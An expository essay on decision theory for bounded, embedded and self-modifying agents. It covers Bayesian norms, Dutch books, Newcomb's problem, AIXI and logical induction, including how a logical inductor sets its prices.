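# Bounded, self-modifying agents in place of the ideal Bayesian agent: what changes for decision theory and values

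## The ideal Bayesian agent and what it takes for granted

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm or a program) should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. Its standard model is the ideal Bayesian agent, which assigns a degree of belief to every proposition, revises those degrees by the rules of probability as evidence arrives, and picks the act whose possible results are best on average, judged by its own preferences. Real agents fall short of this model because they have limited time and memory, they are parts of the world they act on, and some of them can change how they decide. Theorists who study rational choice for such agents usually start from the ideal agent and ask which of its features they have to give up.

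### Credences, evidence and expected utility

A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in rain is 80% confident that it will rain. Bayesians hold credences to two norms, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* as Probabilism and Conditionalization. Probabilism is the demand that credences obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, every tautology gets 1, and the credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B whenever A and B cannot both be true. Conditionalization governs learning. When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E:

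$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \,\&\, E)}{P(E)}$$

In effect she throws out every possibility in which E is false and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1.

The agent also needs utilities to get from belief to action. These are numbers that measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility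 of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

Now suppose she looks outside first and sees a clear sky, which she had expected with probability 0.25 if rain was coming and 0.75 if it was not. Her credence in rain drops to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or one third. Leaving the umbrella is now worth about 6.7, so she leaves it at home.

The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the walker's utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would rank the three outcomes exactly as before, but at her original credence leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it. Only a change of zero point or unit, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, is sure to preserve every choice.

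### The Dutch book argument

The best-known argument for obeying the probability axioms uses bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and treats her credences as fair prices. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1.10 to get $1 back and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

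Any set of prices that violates the probability axioms allows such a book. This is the Dutch book theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* proves axiom by axiom. In the simplest case, an agent prices a ticket at 90 cents, and the ticket pays a dollar if some tautology holds. A bookmaker buys the ticket from her at that price and collects the dollar. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955: if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

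Philosophers dispute how much this establishes. An agent with incoherent credences may never meet a clever bookmaker, and she can always refuse to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that the same faulty prices allow a set of bets on which she is sure to win, so the possibility of a sure loss cannot be the only objection to her credences. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the argument, took incoherence to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the walker's mistake is valuing a guaranteed dollar at $1.10, and the ten-cent loss is only a symptom. This seems the better reading, though it leaves open what to demand of an agent that cannot recognise every tautology.

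### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

The Dutch book argument concerns credences. For utilities the usual support is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences with a certain structure behave as though numbers lay behind them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous one in 1944. Their agent has preferences among lotteries, each of which yields various prizes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the conditions in three axioms:

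- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two lotteries, and if she ranks P at least as high as Q and Q at least as high as R, she ranks P at least as high as R.
- **Archimedean.** If she ranks Q between P and R, then some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q.
- **Independence.** If she ranks P at least as high as Q, she keeps that ranking when a chance of the same third lottery dilutes both of them equally.

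If her preferences satisfy all three, there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem starts with an agent's preferences and derives numbers that represent them, so it doesn't explain how she makes up her mind. On the orthodox view, as the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* describes it, rational choosers act as if they maximise expected utility, but they need not calculate it or even have the concept. Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg have argued further that being representable by a utility function is not the same as having one. The same preferences also fit a description on which the agent's credences break the probability axioms and she fails to maximise expected utility, so we need some reason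 besides the theorem to describe her as an expected utility maximiser.

The theorem also does not show that the axioms are requirements of reason. An agent who has no view about which of two careers is better violates Ordering, and many philosophers do not consider her irrational. The axioms constrain preferences only at a single time, so someone who prefers tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday violates none of them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived them from preferences among acts, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker assigned both probability and desirability to propositions.

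### Newcomb's problem

The definition of expected utility contained a loose phrase: the probability of an outcome *if* the agent performs the act. Two schools read the "if" differently, and a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 pulls them apart. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds 1,000 dollars. The opaque one holds either a million dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to leave the other one behind. She knows all of this. The payoffs in dollars, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, are:

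| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In evidential decision theory, the "if" is an ordinary conditional probability, such as the probability that she gets the million given that she takes one box. Suppose she is 90% confident that the prediction is correct, whether she supposes that she takes one box or both, and that her utility is linear in money. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000. Two-boxing has 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000, so by this theory she should take one box.

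Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The predictor has already acted, so her credence $x$ that the million is there is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000x$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000x + 1{,}000$, so she should take both boxes whatever $x$ is.

One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that each one-boxer could have had 1,000 dollars more by taking both boxes. Some causal theorists grant that a rational person would prepare for the problem by becoming disposed to one-box, but insist that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are in place. The same puzzle arises without a fanciful predictor. If two isolated prisoners know that they think exactly alike, each one's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause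 the other to do so.

### AIXI, the ideal in one line

The walker came equipped with a short list of possibilities and sensible credences. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what an agent would look like that needed neither, and in 2000 proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it initially knows nothing about. Agent and environment take turns. At each step $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. This is the rule for choosing the action, in the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*:

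$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents one hypothesis about how the environment works. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program; it takes $q$ and the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The length of the program in bits is $\ell(q)$, so the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ halves with every extra bit, and a hypothesis ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The constraint under the last sum performs conditioning over all programs at once, by keeping only those whose output matches both everything the agent has seen so far and the particular future under consideration.

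The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the final step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima to its left represent the planning. For each action, the agent averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, assumes it will then pick the best next action, averages again, and so on to the end. "Arg max" selects the action with the highest resulting value. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Epicurus for keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, Ockham for favouring simple ones, Bayes for the mixture and Richard Bellman for the planning.

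AIXI is incomputable because there is no general way to determine whether a program will ever halt, so it serves only as a standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent that learns from reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Hutter, puts "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. However, the standard depends on the prior weights. Jan Leike and Hutter described a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will earn it zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns some reward, the agent has good reason to stick to it, and so never collects the evidence that would change this belief.

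### Four assumptions

The ideal Bayesian agent depends on four assumptions, which are unusually easy to see in AIXI. The agent is logically omniscient, a Cartesian boundary separates it from its environment, its hypotheses include the true one, and nothing can alter its decision rule or utility function.

Logical omniscience is certainty of every logical truth and of everything that follows from what one believes. It comes from the axiom about tautologies, which many authors strengthen to cover all logical or all necessary truths. In 1967 Savage illustrated the difficulty with a bet on a remote digit of π. A sensible person who has not worked out the digit might give each of the ten candidates a credence of one tenth. But the digit follows from the definition of π, so a person who complied fully with the theory would have to compute it before betting, even if the computation cost more than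 the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but said he could not prove it. The problem does not arise for AIXI, because its rule uses the output of every program as if computing it took no time.

A Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, is a fixed line between agent and environment that only actions and observations cross. Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote their survey at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrate it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which one it is, but he knows how each would respond to any input.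 He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about, so she has no function to feed inputs into. She is smaller than that world and cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can study and change herself, and things around her can change her too. Demski and Garrabrant class AIXI with Alexei and call both "dualistic". The walker belongs with them, because her decision table separates her acts from states of the world, which are outside her control, and no state in it ever rules out an act.

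The assumption about hypotheses is called realizability or, in game theory, a grain of truth. It requires the agent to start by giving some positive probability to the process that really generates its experience. Conditioning only rescales the possibilities already on the agent's list, so a hypothesis that begins at zero stays there. AIXI's list is enormous. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, AIXI's only assumption about the environment is that it is sampled from a computable distribution. That assumption still matters, because Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically do well only when the true environment is in their class of hypotheses, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) acknowledges.

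The assumption that the agent's rule and goals stay fixed is easy to overlook because no symbol in the formula represents it. It is implicit in the maxima over later actions. When AIXI evaluates an action, it assumes that at every step up to $m$ it will still choose by the same rule, to maximize the same sum of rewards. Neither its actions nor anything in the environment can change the rule or the goal.

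### Bounded, embedded and self-modifying agents

An agent can depart from the ideal in one respect and keep to it in others. A *bounded* agent has limited time, memory and computing power. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon called for a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it models, smaller than that world and continuous with it. A *self-modifying* agent can take actions that change its later decision rule, beliefs or goals.

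Hutter's AIXItl is bounded but not embedded, since it acts on its environment from outside, as AIXI does. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that it is AIXI with a cap on the length and running time of the programs it considers. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* describes agents that use a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, and that randomises where any fixed answer would be contradictory. These agents are embedded in that they can reason about themselves and one another as ordinary parts of the environment, but they have unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs.

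Self-modification is also separable from boundedness and embeddedness. If Alexei's controller had an extra button that permanently changed which games he enjoys, he could modify himself and would keep all his other powers. A small robot that cannot write to the memory holding its program is bounded and embedded but cannot modify itself. Outside invented cases, these properties tend to occur together. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts, as Demski and Garrabrant observe. Her world is also much larger than she is and may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her actions end and her environment begins.

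## Being uncertain about logic and mathematics

Anyone who has been unsure about a piece of arithmetic falls short of logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a program we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out the answer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The second kind of uncertainty is logical, because we could resolve it by thinking alone, whereas thinking cannot tell us how the coin landed. An agent can also be logically uncertain about itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) models agents that do not yet know their own policy, so for them "I do this" is neither a tautology nor a contradiction.

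### How the axioms require omniscience

The probability axioms leave no room for logical uncertainty. Suppose that A entails B.

1. "B or not B" is a tautology, and its two halves cannot both be true, so $P(B) + P(\neg B) = 1$.
2. A and not-B cannot both be true either, so the credence in "A or not B" is $P(A) + P(\neg B)$. No credence exceeds 1, so neither does this sum.
3. Therefore $P(A) \leq 1 - P(\neg B) = P(B)$.

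If A entails B, the rules of probability require an agent to be at least as confident of B as she is of A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and count arithmetical consequences as entailments. If B is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so she must be at least as sure of B as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, she must be at least that sure of its negation. A credence of one tenth in B breaks the rules in either case. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

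The trouble comes from the phrase "cannot both be true". Whether two sentences can both be true is a fact of logic, and the agent's credences have to fit that fact even if she has not discovered it.

Deleting an axiom does not help much. Without the axiom about tautologies, an agent may give every sentence a credence of 0. Without additivity, she may be certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1, and she still has to recognise every tautology. A milder change is to require $P(A) \leq P(B)$ only once the agent has proved that A entails B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what her credences should be before then. They were tempted to raise their own credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes. The relaxed rule does not determine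 whether they should have raised it, or by how much.

### Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

Ian Hacking proposed a relaxation of this kind in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the agent knows. Her credences in two claims then constrain each other only once she knows that the claims conflict, and a new proof can change her credences just as an observation can.

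Daniel Garber came to the subject through the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference, physicists took this as strong support for the new theory. But if an agent is already certain of the evidence $E$, conditioning on it does not change its probability for the theory $H$, because $P(H \mid E) = P(H)$ when $P(E) = 1$.

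In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber suggested that physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory entails the anomaly. He added sentences of the form "H entails E" to the agent's language and treated them as simple, unanalysed claims. An agent who accepts both H and "H entails E" must also accept E. Garber proved that she can obey this rule and still give every such entailment sentence a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

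Discovering an entailment can then support a theory. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.2 in general relativity. She thinks the theory is 60% likely to entail the anomaly if the theory is true and 20% likely if it is false. When she learns that it does, her credence rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 0.43. The proposal shows that this can happen, but doesn't explain why the entailment should be likelier if the theory is true. Garber's agent also still knows every logical truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". In a 1990 review of the field, Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution.

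Haim Gaifman narrowed the demand for coherence further in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). His agent assigns probabilities within a limited stock of sentences, and they need only be coherent with respect to the deductions she can carry out. Her probabilities may change as the context adds sentences or she finds new proofs. This fits mathematicians' practice fairly well, but it is again mostly a theory of which constraints to lift.

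### The cost of coherence

Keeping credences coherent is computationally hard even when the only logic involved is that of "and", "or" and "not". Take a list of sentences built from these words, with a credence for each. The list is coherent if some probability distribution over the possible combinations of true and false would yield those credences. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether such a list is coherent is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. Most computer scientists believe there is none.

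The proof starts with the case where every credence on the list is 1. The list is then coherent exactly when all the sentences can be true together. Deciding that is the original NP-complete problem, so checking coherence is at least as hard. The proof then shows that a coherent list of $m$ credences can be verified quickly, because it always has a witness that spreads its probability over at most $m + 1$ combinations of truth values.

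The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak in which checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency means going through about 1.4 tredecillion cases, a 43-digit number. This would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The cases are the $2^{140}$ ways to mark each belief true or false. The article mistakenly calls them pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. Methods that avoid checking every case often succeed, so the example illustrates the worst case rather than the usual one.

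The situation is worse for arithmetic, because no program can compute a coherent set of credences. If one could, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and add each sentence or its negation to the axioms, whichever was more probable given the earlier choices. A computer could then generate a consistent theory that settles every arithmetical question, but the incompleteness theorems of Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser show that this is impossible.

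### A bookmaker with limited computing power

If coherence is unattainable, the Dutch book argument must set too high a standard. The bookmaker needed no inside information in the rain ticket example, since he profited whether or not it rained, but he does need it for the digit of π. Suppose the walker will buy or sell for ten cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7. Logic permits only one outcome, so one of those trades is certain to lose her money, but the bookmaker has to compute the digit to know which one. As Eells noted, a bookmaker can run this kind of Dutch book whenever he knows a logical fact that the other party doesn't. He has the same kind of advantage as someone who has seen tomorrow's weather, and losing to such a person is no sign of irrationality.

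Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test. Logical induction provides one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power as well as the agent's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the idea using a stock market in which no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time should earn unlimited profits at finite risk.

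The market runs for infinitely many days. A *deductive process* publishes a list of proved sentences that grows over time but is always finite. On day $n$, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Each day, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, where a price of 0.75 represents a credence of 75%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at these prices, and a share is worth one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

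A *trader* is a program that issues orders each day based on all prices so far, including today's. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day $n$ grows at most polynomially in $n$. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, given a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, and no price would balance the market. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between.

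In one example, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. Its net spending is $2.47. Once the deductive process has settled both statements about 1 + 1, the four shares the trader bought are worth $4 and the three it sold are worth nothing. The trader still owes a dollar if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so its profit is $0.53 in that case and $1.53 otherwise.

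Since many sentences stay unsettled, the definition values a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A plausible world on day $n$ is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published by day $n$ true. It may be impossible for reasons that nobody has yet discovered. Let $T_i$ be the cash and shares the trader gains or gives up on day $i$, and $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ their value in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

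$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" were stuck at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would grow only until the deductive process published the sum, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also exploit the market through sentences that are never proved or disproved. If "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every plausible world once the proof appears.

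### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market for any deductive process. The construction starts with a single trader. Given a list of prices, it adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell) and cuts the results off at 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost a dollar and sells only those that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough to the unchanged list that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, which keeps its total gain over all days below one dollar.

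The algorithm pools all the traders so that it can deal with them at once. It lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each possible program with each possible polynomial time limit, and trader number $k$ starts on day $k$. It runs each trader with every budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, scaling down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than $b$ dollars in a plausible world. The version of trader $k$ with budget $b$ gets weight $2^{-k-b}$ in the pool, which ensures that the pool can never lose more than two dollars. If any single trader could exploit the market, its profits would eventually far exceed that amount, and the pool would exploit the market too.

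Each day the algorithm works out the pool's orders and sets prices to counter them. The pool never gains as much as a dollar, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore neither does any individual trader.

### What a logical inductor learns

Each of the main theorems is proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, a simple trader could exploit them. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. Since no trader can do this forever, every price converges to a limit. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms, with every theorem priced at 1 and every disprovable sentence at 0.

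A logical inductor is distinguished by learning patterns long before it has proofs. Merely converging to the truth on provable sentences is easy, since a program could give every sentence a credence of 0 and switch to 1 whenever it found a proof. For any sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ that a computer can write down in polynomial time, the inductor's credence in $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input $n$ grows. The sentence "On input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write and slow to verify, but for large $n$ the inductor is nearly certain of it by day $n$, even if the program would need a trillion days to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing confidence in Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose formulas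 kept turning out to be right, though Hardy could check them only slowly.

Logical inductors also learn relations between sentences. In the same example, the credences in "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" eventually sum to nearly 1, even though the inductor has not yet determined which is true. This is a computable substitute for coherence, because the credences fit those logical relations that an efficient program can list.

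Suppose the inductor prices infinitely many sentences in an efficiently computable sequence at about 80% on their day. The calibration theorem guarantees that if the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the fraction may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence whose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false depending on whether one remote digit of π is even. A credence of 50% in each sentence is sensible, yet after a cluster of a billion true sentences, someone who had assigned it would look badly miscalibrated. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the fraction of true sentences keeps returning to about the assigned probability.

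These results give Savage's bettor an answer. Let $\varphi_n$ be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position is the value of the Ackermann function at $(n, n)$. This function grows so quickly that nobody could hope to compute the digit by day $n$, though the claim is short. Assume that no efficient trader, even one that watches the prices, can pick out a subsequence in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. Then the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 10%. If it stayed at 15%, a trader could keep selling shares for 15 cents each, pay out a dollar on about one in ten, and earn an average of 5 cents a share, as long as it limited how many bets were unsettled at once. The price of each claim still moves to 0 or 1 eventually, when the deductive process settles it.

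The assumption about π is plausible but unproved. It also replaces chance with something relative to the agent, since the digits are fixed and only look random to a reasoner with too little time to compute them.

### Belief changes that are not Bayesian updates

A logical inductor does not revise its credences, or prices, by Conditionalization. The clearest case is a credence of 0, which conditioning can never raise. The algorithm gives a non-zero price to only finitely many sentences on any day, so nearly every sentence starts at zero, and the prices of the true ones have to rise later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the sequence of prices would still count as a logical inductor even if someone replaced every price on day 23 with zero.

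A single day's prices may not be coherent enough to condition on. If the inductor has not yet learned how "and" works for φ and ψ, it might price "φ and ψ" at 0.12 and ψ at 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ equal to 12. The definition caps such ratios at 1. With this cap, conditional prices behave well in the long run, because conditioning a logical inductor on an extra axiom gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. But the inductor does not ordinarily update its prices from one day to the next by conditioning on that day's theorems. Prices may change because a new trader has joined the pool, or because an old one has made or lost money.

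Richard Jeffrey had argued for a looser view of learning on other grounds. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he described someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. It seems green, but it might be blue or just possibly violet. The glimpse changes her credences without making her certain of any proposition that she could condition on. Jeffrey's rule lets experience set new credences for the colours $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ directly, and carries the change over to any other proposition H:

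$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\, P_{\text{new}}(E_i)$$

Conditionalization is the special case in which one of the colours gets a credence of 1. Jeffrey later dropped the requirement that all learning follow a fixed rule and called the resulting position radical probabilism.

Abram Demski defends a version of it in *Radical Probabilism* (2020), using logical inductors to model how such an agent might work. Part of his case concerns the betting argument for Conditionalization, which relies on a bookmaker who knows in advance how the agent will respond to evidence. Suppose the walker's credence in rain given a clear sky is one third, but the bookmaker knows that she will move to one half if she sees a clear sky. This morning he buys from her, for 33 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and they agree to cancel this sale if the sky is not clear. He also sells her, for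 4.5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the sky is clear. Her credence in a clear sky is 0.45, so she considers both prices fair. If the sky is clear, he then sells her a rain ticket for 50 cents. The two rain tickets offset each other, and she loses about 11 cents overall. If the sky is not clear, she loses 4.5 cents.

The bookmaker can plan this only if he knows this morning what her credence will become. If it were going to move to one fifth, he would have needed to sell her the first ticket instead of buying it. An agent who is still thinking about a mathematical question usually cannot state such a plan, because she won't know where her thinking leads until she has done it. A weaker constraint still applies, which is that her credence today should match what she expects it to be tomorrow on average, since otherwise she could profit from trading against herself.

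Demski's argument removes a reason for insisting on Conditionalization, but it does not support any particular alternative. Radical probabilism by itself permits many changes of mind, including foolish ones. Logical induction excludes those that an efficient trader could profit from without limit.

### What the guarantees leave out

The theorems describe only what happens eventually, and the day-23 result shows how little they imply about any given moment. A market can have absurd prices for the first million days and still pass the test if it behaves well afterwards. So the theory does not rule out assigning a 99% probability to a particular digit of π being a 7.

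There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of 1. We could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether its price was too low after the deadline. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price has a limit below 1, so the check would eventually find a price that was too low. This procedure would decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, which no program can do.

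The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It searches through lists of prices by brute force and checks each list against every combination of true and false for the sentences that the traders mention, which requires the same exponential table that Cherniak's supercomputer could not complete. Polynomial-time traders cannot exploit the algorithm because it does far more work than any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision, so Savage's question about the cost of thinking remains open.

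A logical inductor becomes nearly certain of each instance of "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2". But if the axioms do not prove that this holds for all inputs, its credence in the general statement converges to a value below 1. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should approach certainty in a universal claim as she sees all of its instances. No computable method whose beliefs become coherent in the limit can meet this requirement.

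### Whether omniscience is the right ideal

A logical inductor's beliefs become coherent only at the end of an infinite process. Philosophers disagree about how much authority that ideal has over thinkers who never reach it. Ralph Wedgwood pictures the rational probability function as belonging to an angel in the thinker's head who knows the thinker's mental states and does every calculation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for starting with an ideal reasoner. The first is an analogy with physicists, who study motion without friction before adding it. The second is that rationality seems to come in degrees, so the best possible reasoner gives a standard for measuring others. For example, a reflective adult checks more of her beliefs for consistency than a young child does, and seems more rational for it, though neither could check them all.

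The encyclopedia also reports doubts about comparing ideal agents to frictionless models in physics. Physicists treat the frictionless model as a first step towards more accurate ones, whereas many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. It is also unclear whether a being with every consequence immediately available would reason at all.

If we judge reasoners only by the credences they would reach with unlimited computing, we cannot explain why we prefer a logical inductor to a program that gives every sentence a credence of 0 until it finds a proof. Both converge to the right credence in every theorem. We prefer the inductor because of what it believes before the proofs arrive, given how much computing it has done.

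In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that limits matter to thought in the same way as they matter to action. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and it might be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could manage the walk. Similarly, we cannot be rationally required to make inferences that we are unable to make, and may not be required to make those that take more effort than they are worth. Thorstad therefore puts more weight on how people inquire than on the beliefs they end up with, and holds that using rules of thumb that ignore some of the evidence is often the rational way to inquire. Good methods can produce incoherent beliefs, and avoiding the incoherence might have required wasteful methods.

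A defender of the ideal can accept much of this by distinguishing two kinds of assessment, one for ideal agents and one for us. Thorstad leaves that option open and does not argue that ideal epistemology is unnecessary. But he leans towards a single kind of rationality that takes our limits into account, just as we have no separate notion of rational action for people who can lift boulders.

Robert Pasnau defends more modest ideals. He begins with the most perfect state that beings like us could attain, then asks how much of it we can apply to everyday life. He thinks Bayesian calculation is too complex for ordinary people. Thorstad replies that Bayesian methods become feasible once the theory includes the thinker's limits. Someone trying to identify a distant tree might draw a few samples from her beliefs about it and choose the most common answer. If 70% of the samples are pines, she judges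 that it is a pine. The reply works for judgments like this, where the thinker can draw relevant samples from memory. It is less obvious what to sample for an unproved theorem, and there the logical inductor's record of success on similar sentences seems a better guide.

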